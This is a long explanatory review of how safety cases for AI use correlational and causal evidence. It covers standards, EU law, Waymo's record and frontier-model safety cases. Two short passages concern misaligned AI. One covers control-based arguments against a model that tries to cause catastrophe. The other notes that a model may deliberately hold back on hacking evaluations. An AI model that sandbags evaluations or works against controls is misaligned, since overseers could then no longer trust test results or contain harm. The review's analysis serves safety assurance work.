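# Correlational Evidence and Causal Demonstration in Safety Arguments for AI

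## Assurance arguments, correlation and causation

An assurance argument sets out why a system has a required property, such as safety or security, and backs each claim with evidence. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. Builders of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long written safety cases. More recently, researchers and developers have extended the practice to systems that learn from data, including the perception software of automated vehicles, industrial machines that use AI to protect workers, and frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

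Older safety cases rely on the system's design. An engineer can start from a precise specification, list the ways each part might fail, and work out the consequences. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes why this approach breaks down for trained systems. Nobody specifies their full behaviour in advance, developers discover their capabilities only after training, and evaluators often judge them against an existing system or by a proxy measure. Safety arguments for these systems therefore rely less on deduction and more on induction and statistics. Much of the resulting evidence is correlational, showing that good test results and safe behaviour occur together but not what makes the system safe. Specialists disagree about how strong a safety claim such evidence can support, and about when a developer should have to provide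 a causal demonstration, meaning evidence that changing one factor changes the outcome.

### What an assurance argument contains

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (ISO, 2022) defines an assurance case, the general form of a safety case, as an "auditable artefact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim", based on tangible evidence and made for a given context. In discussing frontier AI, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the classic definition of a safety case, which covers "a given application in a given operating environment". A case for one use therefore does not transfer to another by default.

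A safety argument for a robot that carries goods around a warehouse might claim that, in that warehouse, the robot fails to stop for fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who step into its path. The evidence is a log of 3,000 staged crossings in which the robot stopped every time. The log supports the claim because the test team chose the crossings to match those of an ordinary working day, and a robot with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would have less than a 5% chance of stopping in all 3,000. A sceptic can question the log (perhaps the recorder missed a failure) or the reasoning (perhaps nobody in the staged crossings was carrying a tall box). Safety engineers call such a stated doubt a defeater.

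ISO calls an argument valid if true premises make the conclusion necessarily true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. This is stricter than it looks, and the robot argument fails the test as it stands because an unsafe robot could get through 3,000 crossings by luck. Elsewhere the standard allows for less certainty, since its objective is a convincing argument with a specified range of validity or level of confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) instead proposes that each step from claim to claim should be logically valid, with evidence supporting only the "leaf claims" that are not broken down further. Under that scheme, most correlational evidence supports leaf claims, and the statement that the staged crossings match real ones becomes a separate claim that can be challenged.

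ISO specifies the structure and vocabulary of assurance cases but explicitly sets no requirements for the quality of their contents, including the evidence.

### Correlation, confounding and intervention

Two quantities correlate when knowing one changes what to expect of the other. In symbols, P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y among cases where X holds, differs from P(Y), its overall probability. For example, shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely than others to buy floss, and a shop can see this in its records. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives this example and summarizes the causal theory that much of the safety literature now uses.

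An intervention sets X to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to take. Pearl writes the resulting probability of Y as P(Y | do(X)). A shop cannot learn from its sales records alone how doubling a price would affect sales, because whatever caused earlier price rises, such as a shortage, may also have changed demand.

A common cause of that kind is called a confounder, and it can distort a result as well as obscure it. Suppose a company runs 2,000 of the warehouse robots and has fitted half of them with a speed limiter, mostly those that work in busy halls. These invented figures give the share of robots that had a collision within a year.

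| | Robots with limiter | Had a collision | Robots without limiter | Had a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy halls | 800 | 6% | 200 | 10% |
| Quiet halls | 200 | 1% | 800 | 2% |
| All halls | 1,000 | 5.0% | 1,000 | 3.6% |

Robots with a limiter collide less often than those without one in both busy and quiet halls. Across the fleet, however, limiters are associated with more collisions, because crowding led the company to fit limiters and also causes collisions. A manager who reads only the bottom row will wrongly conclude that the limiter causes collisions.

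To estimate what the limiter itself does, an analyst compares like with like inside each type of hall, then weights the halls by their share of the whole fleet and not by their share among robots with limiters:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Here Y is a collision, X is the limiter and Z is the type of hall. Half the robots work in each type, so a limiter on every robot would give a collision rate of 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.5%. With no limiters, the rate would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. The limiter therefore cuts the risk by over two-fifths, even though robots with limiters collide more often in the raw data.

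This calculation assumes that crowding is the only thing affecting both the fitting of limiters and the number of collisions. Pearl points out that in a three-variable case like this, the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption. If the company also sent its most careful staff to work beside the robots with limiters, the 3.5% is wrong, and nobody could tell from the table. Random assignment avoids this problem because a coin toss that decides which robots get a limiter doesn't depend on crowding or staff. When nobody can randomise and the assumptions are too weak to determine the effect, Pearl calls the question non-identifiable. Analysts can sometimes still put upper and lower bounds on the effect, which is the subject of *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025).

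Pearl's ranking has three levels, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently, such as whether a robot that had no limiter and hit somebody would have done so with one. Pearl writes such quantities as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Courts reason this way when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Even a perfect randomised trial does not generally answer the question, since nobody can rerun the accident with the limiter on. A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer questions about intervention and association, but passive observation alone never yields the effect of an intervention,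 "regardless of how big the data".

### What people mean by "experiment" and "causality"

How much experiments strengthen a safety argument based on correlation depends on what the experimenters did. They may have run successive versions of the robot's software round the same course every week and found each time that versions with a higher detection score had fewer collisions. Repeating this measurement of an association makes a fluke less likely, but it does not remove a confounder. If the later versions also came with better brakes, the pattern will return every week, and the score may have nothing to do with it.

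Experimenters could also assign speed limiters to robots by lot and count collisions. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the limiters caused the difference, even if nobody can tell whether the slower robots stop in a shorter distance or workers notice them sooner. The experimenters changed one factor and the outcome changed with it, so people are mistaken when they call such a result "merely correlational", as they sometimes do, on the grounds that its mechanism is unknown.

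Ordinary testing can look like either correlational evidence or causal demonstration. When staff stage a crossing, they intervene by putting a person in front of the robot. Because the person is the factor they vary, the test shows how this robot responds to people, but not what the limiter or the training data contributed to that response.

"Rigorous causality" is just as ambiguous. It can mean an identified effect, where the data and justified assumptions together fix the value of P(Y | do(X)), or a known mechanism, the steps by which the cause produces its effect. Medical regulators are used to arguments about mechanisms. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) describes how developers of health products argue for "biological plausibility" by anchoring clinical results in a well-evidenced causal pathway. For example, the maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor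 shows that the device reads a light-absorption signal that tracks blood flow. The paper's other example is a brain-scan marker for dementia that correlates with an accepted biochemical indicator, so part of the "pathway" can itself be a correlation. Knowing a mechanism is also not enough to determine the size of the net effect. For example, a slow robot needs less room to stop, but workers may also step closer to it.

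Logical proof is a third thing that people ask for under the same name. It establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, not that one thing causes another. If one premise is that the test crossings match those in daily use, and that premise is false, the robot can be dangerous even though the proof is valid.

### Which claim the argument makes

The simplest assurance claim is that the failure rate is low in stated conditions. ISO gives the example of a hazard with a probability below 10⁻³ in a year. Such a claim doesn't require do() because it concerns P(failure | conditions of use), a quantity at the level of association. A developer can estimate this probability without knowing why the system fails, given a representative sample in which situations occur as often as they do in use.

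A developer may claim that a metric indicates safety, for instance that a detector's accuracy on a library of images shows how often a robot will hit somebody. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions, grants that better accuracy suggests better quality, but states that it is not generally enough to ensure the required safety properties. A metric may also predict safety across existing products and stop doing so once developers work to raise it, because they can raise it without reducing the hazard. Buyers who only want to rank finished products need the correlation to hold, but a developer who uses the metric as a target needs to know how raising it affects harm, which is a question about intervention. Proxies can also fail more for some groups than for others. Williams and colleagues cite the use of health costs as a proxy for medical need, which produced racial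 bias in healthcare.

The claim that a safety measure lowers risk is causal: it means that P(harm | do(measure)) is smaller than P(harm | do(no measure)). The limiter figures show how misleading observed rates can be about that comparison. To support the claim, the developer must either randomise or otherwise control who gets the measure, or defend a causal model that justifies estimating the effect from records.

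A safety argument may also claim that a system will stay safe when it or its surroundings change. After such a change, the past failure rate, however well measured, describes conditions that no longer hold. Pearl argues that associations cannot identify which mechanisms a change has affected, and that robustness to new conditions therefore requires a causal model of the environment. BIS's text gives the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If the plant runs the machine faster, the sensor readings look the same, but the safe distance grows and the model's answers become wrong. Changes can also come from outside the company, and Lee and colleagues note that a company that builds on another firm's language model may find that the firm has updated it without notice. Developers can avoid the causal question by retesting after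 every change and claiming only a low failure rate in the new conditions. ISO does expect them to maintain an assurance case as the system, its use and its environment evolve. But retesting works only for changes that somebody notices, and only if use of the system can wait for the results.

The dispute over correlation and causation depends largely on which of these claims is being made, and the main positions are easier to reconcile once that is clear. ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows statistical evidence to suffice where absolute proof is impossible for a core function: a developer may justify a target failure rate and demonstrate empirically that the system meets it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) accepts correlations that engineers have investigated empirically, within a causal account of how weaknesses in a model lead to failures. *Causal Bayesian Networks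 for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) treats association alone as insufficient, both for the safety argument and for the choice of safety measures. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) calls for engineers to prove logically that the safety goal follows from the evidence.

Simon Burton's name is on two of those four papers, written within months of each other, so the papers hardly come from rival schools. A causal account can supply the premises of a proof, and a statistical test can show whether one of those premises is true. The remaining disagreement extends even to the plain failure rate. Burton observes that nobody can fully describe how often each situation arises in a domain as complex as road traffic, so any measured rate depends on the mix of easy and dangerous situations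 in the test. The warehouse team has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it can't judge whether 3,000 crossings represent a year's work without already having some idea of what makes the robot fail.

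## What standards, laws and published safety cases accept as evidence

The main safety standards for machinery, vehicles and aircraft rarely mention correlation or causation. They require engineers to reason about causes when looking for hazards and writing requirements, but then largely accept measured performance as evidence that the finished product meets those requirements. An assessor has to judge whether the measurements are related to the causes.

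### Measures against known kinds of fault

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable systems that keep equipment safe, such as the controller that stops a press when somebody reaches into it. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles (*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025), and DO-178C serves a similar purpose for aircraft software.

Engineers use failure rates to assess random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures are systematic. IEC 61508 includes causation in its definition of systematic failures, which are "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". *Artificial Intelligence* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), a reprint of ISO/IEC TR 5469, quotes the definition. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation will remove such failures.

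Since nobody can list a program's bugs in advance, IEC 61508 prescribes techniques for preventing and exposing them, and it demands more rigour when a safety function has to remove more risk. The techniques range from coding rules, such as limits on recursion, to formal proof and fault trees. A fault tree traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, DO-178C requires a test that amounts to a small causal demonstration. Suppose a program stops a robot when something presses its bumper or its camera reports a person. The tester must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, for instance by pressing and releasing the bumper while the camera reports nobody. IEC 61508 includes the same technique, but it loses most of its value on a neural network. TR 5469 points out that these networks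 typically have no branching statements. They store what they have learned in numerical parameters, and processing a few images may execute every line of the code.

Prescribing a technique makes sense only if the technique reduces dangerous failures, which is a causal claim. TR 5469 refers to a "robust body of knowledge" on avoiding systematic failures in conventional software, yet its nineteen tables of techniques from IEC 61508 give no figure for how many failures any technique prevents. Field records would be hard to interpret, because companies apply the strictest methods to their most dangerous functions and probably also assign their best engineers to those projects. Aviation's good record suggests that the regime as a whole works, but nobody can credit that record to any one technique.

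Researchers have directly tested one of the prescribed measures, diverse redundancy, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system compares their answers, on the assumption that the programs will fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program. Over a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. The technique may still reduce failures, but by less than multiplying the individual failure rates would suggest.

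### Acceptance criteria for systems that work as designed

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing in a vehicle has broken. For example, a camera that works as specified may still miss a pale lorry against a bright sky. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the weaknesses the standard addresses as limits in technical performance or gaps in the specification, either of which can lead to hazardous behaviour under particular triggering conditions. Engineers who apply the standard have to search for those conditions, and much of that work is causal. They need to know whether the camera missed the lorry because of the bright sky or because of the lorry's shape or speed.

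They also need to know when to stop searching. ISO 21448 provides for quantitative acceptance criteria, such as a maximum number of collisions of a given kind per hour of driving. It also provides for validation targets derived from those criteria, such as the number of hours that test vehicles must drive without such a collision. The criteria often come from a comparison with an existing system or with human drivers. Under the French principle GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. A positive risk balance means that automated vehicles cause less harm than human drivers would.

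As with any failure rate, a developer could meet a validation target without understanding any of the failures. But test hours driven in a dry summer provide no evidence about performance in snow, and a team that has identified forty triggering conditions in the laboratory still doesn't know how often they occur in traffic.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 applies across industries and, as a technical report, describes methods without setting requirements.

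Its introduction comes closest to an official position on correlation. Where engineers understand the scientific relationship between the quantities that determine a function's behaviour, it says to expect a "strong correlation" between input and output data, and with it a transparent and sufficiently complete model. Developers can then demonstrate that the model is compatible with safety requirements, which is hard to do where no scientific model exists. A network that estimates a motor's temperature from its current meets this condition because physics links the two, but a network that recognises people in photographs does not, however high its score. The passage treats the correlation as a result of scientific understanding, so a developer who has only the correlation can't cite it in place of that understanding.

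The document then sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only some of the safety requirements, but known additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no suitable methods were known when the document was published. A single product can span several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

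Developers may move a model into an easier class, Class I, if they can extract what it has learned and verify this as engineering knowledge. TR 5469 calls this approach generally more difficult and concentrates on judging models indirectly, from their data, development process and tests. A causal account therefore helps the developer but is not required.

One worked example, similar to the warehouse robot, is a driverless truck that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network estimates depth from the truck's camera images, and software builds a three-dimensional view from these estimates and stops the truck if it finds a safety violation. The example places the network in Class II. To verify it, the manufacturer can use performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole datasets, along with statistical analysis, independent review and a stopping rule fixed in advance.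 None of these requires anyone to find out which image features the network uses to estimate depth. Even the question about interpretability covers only whether people can understand the results and whether the results match what they would expect from the safety requirements.

This indirect approach leaves a gap, which the section on verification describes. In conventional software, engineers usually design safety measures not to interfere with each other, and can test the effect of each one separately. In machine learning, the safety measure is often more training data, such as extra pictures of people in wheelchairs. Nobody can be certain what those pictures did to the model, and they may have weakened its protection against some other risk. A retest will show whether the new model performs better, but not whether the wheelchair pictures were the reason, unless the developer also trains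 an otherwise identical model without them.

The document's criteria for test data partly compensate. They start from the hazard analysis, so every dangerous scenario the analysts identify should have matching test cases. These cases should cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause the risk, in sufficient number and diversity, and the results should stay stable when the input varies in ways a human would consider unimportant. Such a test set can expose weaknesses that an overall accuracy score would hide, but it depends on the analysts having thought of the right causes.

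Explanations of individual decisions carry limited weight. TR 5469 warns that the information a system gives about its decisions can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. Heat maps, which mark the parts of a network that contributed to a decision, can help engineers find what caused it. But an explanation drawn from a network's middle layers is not enough to show that the network behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

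Elsewhere in the text, "correlation" mostly means agreement between a simulation and the real world. For the most demanding applications, one line in an annex suggests checking that the data in each group of test cases contain no correlations beyond the attributes that define the group. If photographers took every picture of a child at midday, for example, a network could learn to rely on short shadows to recognize children. The word "causal" does not appear in the clauses or annexes, although an annex describes fault trees and cause-consequence diagrams as applicable to AI.

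ISO and IEC are developing a successor, the three-part technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Assessors will be able to hold manufacturers to these requirements, which they cannot do with the descriptions in the earlier document. Part 2 will give guidance, and the scope in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* covers topics from risk factors to methods and architectures but does not mention correlation or causation. Part 3 will contain examples. Voting and comments on a committee draft of that part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

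### ISO/PAS 8800 and the stop-sign example

Of these standards, ISO/PAS 8800 gives causation the most prominence. It covers AI in road vehicles and complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The August 2024 draft, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), has a section on "Error concepts, fault models and causal models", with parts on the cause-and-effect chain and classes of root cause. The standard's official scope also includes the evidence required to support an assurance argument.

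Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the standard to a network that recognises traffic signs. He begins with the rule that every refined safety requirement must trace either to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario handed down from the wider vehicle, or to the "potential influencing factors or root causes" of a weakness and its triggering conditions. A developer may therefore derive a performance figure from what the vehicle needs without any explanation of why the network fails.

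Causes can still be considered later. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation among the sources that the standard recommends for deriving requirements.

For stop signs, Hawkins works down from the vehicle to the network:

| Level | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles |
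| Detection | Correct detection in 95% of frames when a sign is within 80 metres |
| Position | Signs located within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of weather, lighting, obstruction and sign damage |
| Fog test | Required precision maintained up to a haze level of 0.5 |

Mean average precision is a single score that reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well it locates them. It is a proxy metric because a low score does not itself hurt anyone. The safety argument must give a reason to believe that a network with a score of 0.90 will miss few enough signs per 1,000 miles. Each step between the rows of the table can fail.

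If a network detects a sign in 95% of frames and its misses are independent, a car that films the sign in 20 frames will almost never miss it in all of them. But low sun can blind a camera for the whole approach, and a network that misses one sign in twenty completely, while detecting the rest in every frame, also scores 95%. Hawkins leaves it to the system architect to specify how many detections the vehicle needs for each sign, which requires knowing what makes the misses occur together.

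The link between the score and the position of a sign is weaker still. Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the threshold, and describes checking that a detection too badly placed to meet the precision requirement also violates the distance requirement. Safety depends on the converse, that a detection which places a sign more than 1.2 metres off also fails the precision requirement. Even if that holds, precision is an average, so the score can be good when some signs are in the wrong place.

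The training data may not be representative, because they consist of about 52,000 images from German roads and the vehicle in the example will drive in the United Kingdom. The developers remove signs that British roads don't have and argue that the cameras are comparable. The images show too little heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic examples, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

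The fog test comes closest to a causal demonstration. Engineers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to existing images and look for the point where the network no longer meets its requirement. Since only the haze changes, it must cause the drop in performance. DeepCert, the method they use, also provides formal verification evidence. But the stated aim is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, and the experiment doesn't measure how drivers perform or how closely a haze level of 0.5 resembles fog on a road. The developer would also need to photograph real signs in measured fog and test people on the photographs.

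ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument that the chosen design and development measures are effective. That is a causal claim, but the requirement, as Hawkins lists it, does not specify a controlled experiment or any other form of evidence. The ISO draft has separate parts on categories of evidence (Burton has proposed four of his own), on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and on evaluating the finished argument. An example argument in an annex attaches extra justifications to an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. The step from artificial haze to real fog is an inference that could benefit from such a justification.

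UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists the topics and pitfalls that the case must address, and mostly leaves the choice of methods and pass marks to the developer and the assessor. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) states that UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 all mandate an assurance argument. This is too strong for TR 5469, which mentions an assurance case only as one way of presenting the reasons for accepting a system.

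### European law

In the European Union, a manufacturer that uses machine learning in a safety component for machinery needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess products. Locherer and colleagues describe how that assessment combines the AI Act with the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027.

The AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Fixing the metrics beforehand stops a manufacturer from searching for one that its product happens to pass. The metric may still be a poor indicator of harm, although the technical documentation must cover how the manufacturer selected it. Under the same article, manufacturers must also use testing to identify the most appropriate risk management measures. That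 requires causal evidence about how the measures affect risk, which a passing result for the finished product doesn't provide.

The Machinery Regulation is no more specific about causation. Manufacturers must document their risk assessment methods and test results, and describe the capabilities and limitations of any safety control that relies on data. Locherer and colleagues point out that neither law mentions assurance arguments. A product that complied with a harmonised standard would be presumed to meet the law, but the lack of such standards for AI complicates approval. Approval therefore depends heavily on the notified body, which under the AI Act can examine datasets and the model and demand further evidence. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027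 and August 2028, which gives standards bodies some more time.

Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for the sensor maker ifm electronic, give the example of an approval test that uses a black cylinder to check whether a safety sensor can detect a person. The cylinder is a reasonable proxy when the sensor is conventional, because engineers understand how the device responds to a dark object of that size. A trained system could learn to recognise the cylinder, along with everything else in a published test catalogue, and pass without being any better at detecting people. As one remedy, the paper suggests that certification authorities build representative datasets that developers have never seen. That would make memorisation much harder, but someone would still have to establish that the hidden data represent the factory.

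For general-purpose models, the most explicit text on method is the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to evaluations with internal and external validity. Internal validity means that a result is accurate within the test setting, which developers can demonstrate by, for example, controlling for confounding variables. External validity means that the result is a good proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company could achieve the first without the second, for instance by accurately measuring how a model answers exam questions about a virus when the concern is what it would help someone do in a laboratory.

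### What published safety cases rely on

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published an account of its safety methods and a record of its driving on public roads in 2020. It published a description of its overall safety case in 2023. Its methods combine hazard analysis, simulation, tests on closed courses and road driving, and it does not use any single metric to decide whether a vehicle is ready.

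Waymo's road record is partly counterfactual. It covers 6.1 million miles in Arizona, most of them with a trained operator behind the wheel. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo's engineers simulated what would have happened otherwise. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in the record, 29 occurred only in simulation. Without these, the software would look safer than it was, because the operators had prevented some of its mistakes. But their inclusion makes the record depend on a model of how the car and the people around it would have behaved.

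The best overview of AI safety cases more widely is the review by Lee and colleagues, which covers 112 studies available by August 2025. They distinguish five types of argument: demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. They also list seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, model-based and operational. These categories can overlap. For example, a developer could support a causal argument with purely empirical evidence, such as a randomised trial of a safety filter.

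In this scheme, developers may use a causal argument, but other kinds are also legitimate. Lee and colleagues instead highlight weaknesses in arguments that compare a system with an existing one without setting an explicit threshold for what is acceptable, and in arguments that present evaluation results without stating any quality criteria for them. For example, a claim that an AI system is "no worse than" the human process it replaces is difficult to assess because many of those processes never had a formal safety assessment either.

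Frontier AI developers were late to adopt safety cases. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four arguments a developer could make that a model will not cause a catastrophe: the model is incapable of causing one, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy despite being capable, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument relies mostly on tests of what the model can do. The second depends on a causal claim that the controls would keep harm unlikely even if the model tried to cause it. The UK AI Security Institute later built on the proposal with a sketch of a safety case based on control and a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills.

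Safety engineers have objected to this work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. The researchers justify the method by its long use in industries such as nuclear power, where the UK formally introduced it in 1965, but that history supports their use of it only if they also adopt those industries' techniques.

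Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of safety cases for frontier AI. In established industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. Frontier proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy, and they think this reduces the argument to saying that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. They write that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engine makers do test for bird strikes, but as one step among many.

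They also find a gap in the reasoning. In the hacking template, a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack has evidence directly beneath it, with no argument explaining why that evidence supports the claim. This is the more serious defect for a reader concerned with correlation. A model may fail a set of hacking exercises because it lacks the skill, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it held back. The evidence is the same in all three cases, and only the missing argument could rule out the last two.

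Some of the criticism is less persuasive. Feakins and colleagues object to a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of development affect one another. That is true, but engineers in other fields also analyse components separately before they assess the whole. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier researchers evaluate models rigorously, and that some have begun to discuss development and training. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their own framework could be adapted for deciding whether to continue training.

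The comparison with aircraft engines also assumes that developers know what their design decisions do. An engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate the effect on its strength. A developer who removes dangerous biology texts from the training data has a plausible reason to expect a safer model, but has to test the model to find out whether it is safer. A careful development record is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an engine, unless the developer has also measured the effects of those decisions.

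Other critics reject the format altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that gathering evidence about risk throughout development is the purpose of a proper safety case. They say his objection resembles an old complaint in their own field about "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision that managers have already made. Both sides would still use evidence of how a model behaves, but they disagree about whether arranging it in an argument for safety makes people more likely to notice what is missing.

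## Formal analyses of the step from evidence to safety claim

Test results support a safety claim only if somebody can explain why they do, and Feakins and colleagues found that the hacking template lacks this explanation. Other researchers have tried to state such explanations precisely. Some treat the step from evidence to claim as a statistical inference, some as a logical proof, and others as a contest between the claim and its denial. These approaches differ in how much a developer must know about what causes failures.

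### From every possible input to a measured failure rate

Burton starts with the condition that an engineer would ideally want to prove:

For every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here M is the complete machine learning system, including any checks on the model's output, A is the set of assumptions about the operating domain, and G is the set of guarantees the output must meet. For the warehouse robot, A might be that the hall is lit and the person is on foot, and G might be that the robot reports the person in time to stop. The formula then means that the robot always reports a pedestrian in a lit hall in time to stop.

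Nobody can check every image that a camera might record. Burton therefore replaces the condition with a probability, in line with the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448:

(Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A and G) ÷ (Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in use, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the system keeps its guarantees. Engineers can't know P(i) exactly, so they count failures in a test instead:

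λ = (tested inputs that meet A but violate G) ÷ (tested inputs that meet A), with 1 − λ > AC

This measured failure rate, λ, is itself a proxy, because the count gives every tested input the same weight. Suppose the robot misses one person in 10,000 in ordinary crossings but one in 20 among people carrying tall boxes, who make up 1% of crossings in daily use. Its true failure rate is about 0.06%. A test without boxes would give about 0.01%, and a test in which half the people carry boxes would give about 2.5%.

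Burton wants test inputs that both represent the operating domain and reveal failures, but these aims conflict. A representative sample of 3,000 crossings would include about 30 people with tall boxes, and the robot would probably miss one or two of them, too few to show that boxes are the problem. A developer can keep separate test sets for estimating the rate and for finding weaknesses, but only the first gives a meaningful λ.

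He sorts the evidence into four categories:

| Category | What engineers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Failure rate of the complete system | Pass rate on representative tests |
| Weaknesses of the model | Properties that could lead to failure | Errors in consecutive frames, sensitivity to noise |
| Operation-time measures | Share of dangerous errors caught in use | Radar check for people the camera missed |
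| Design-time measures | Changes that make weaknesses less likely | Better training data, a narrower operating domain |

He expects no single category to be enough. Direct measurement becomes harder as the target failure rate falls, because the developer must then estimate the rate more exactly. His final formula joins the categories:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

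Each E is a measured property and VT is its validation target. OT is the share of a class of errors that the operation-time measures catch, and DC is the share that they need to catch. Design-time measures have no symbol because their effects appear in new measurements of the other quantities.

The subscript "ind" marks the implication as inductive, so the conclusion can be false even when every condition on the left is true. Burton calls this gap a "leap of faith" and asks developers to keep it small, but he gives no rule for measuring it. The arithmetic is easy for a single class of error. If a network misses 2% of people and the radar catches 95% of those misses, 0.1% of people go undetected, but no formula converts a robustness score and a test coverage figure into a collision rate.

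Knowing how errors arise shortens the step from evidence to safety claim. Burton adapts an older account of how computer systems fail. A limitation in the training data or architecture leaves a weakness in the model, a triggering condition exposes it, the model makes an error, and a failure follows if later checks don't compensate. An engineer who knows this chain can choose better measurements, such as how often errors fall in consecutive frames, a pattern that the 95% detection rate in the stop-sign example could hide. In one entry of his sample analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton traces false alarms to spurious correlations in the training data.

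Burton thinks statistical safety arguments need causal knowledge. He would get it from engineering judgement and from empirical studies of the correlations between the inputs, the models and the safety evidence. He doesn't explain how an engineer should tell a cause from a confounder, and none of his formulas uses Pearl's do-operator.

Suppose the robot misses more people on wet days. Wet floors may be reflecting the lights, or staff may be wearing hooded coats. The measured failure rate is the same either way, but the developer needs to know the cause to choose between matt flooring and more training pictures of hoods.

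### A proof about pedestrian boxes

Cheng and colleagues tried to close the gap between evidence and conclusion completely for one narrow safety claim. A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds, and researchers commonly score it by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. The overlap score, called intersection over union, is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

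A higher score does not necessarily mean greater safety. Suppose the annotator's box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size, but 10 pixels too far to the left, scores 0.67. A predicted box of 80 by 140 pixels that encloses the annotator's box scores only 0.45. If the car's planning software treats everything outside the predicted box as free space, it could steer into the pedestrian's arm with the first box but not with the second. A planner that keeps a wide margin around every box might be safe with either.

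*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) gives a starker example, in which a predicted box passes an overlap threshold of 0.3 without touching the object. This can happen because a box around a thin, slanting object contains mostly background.

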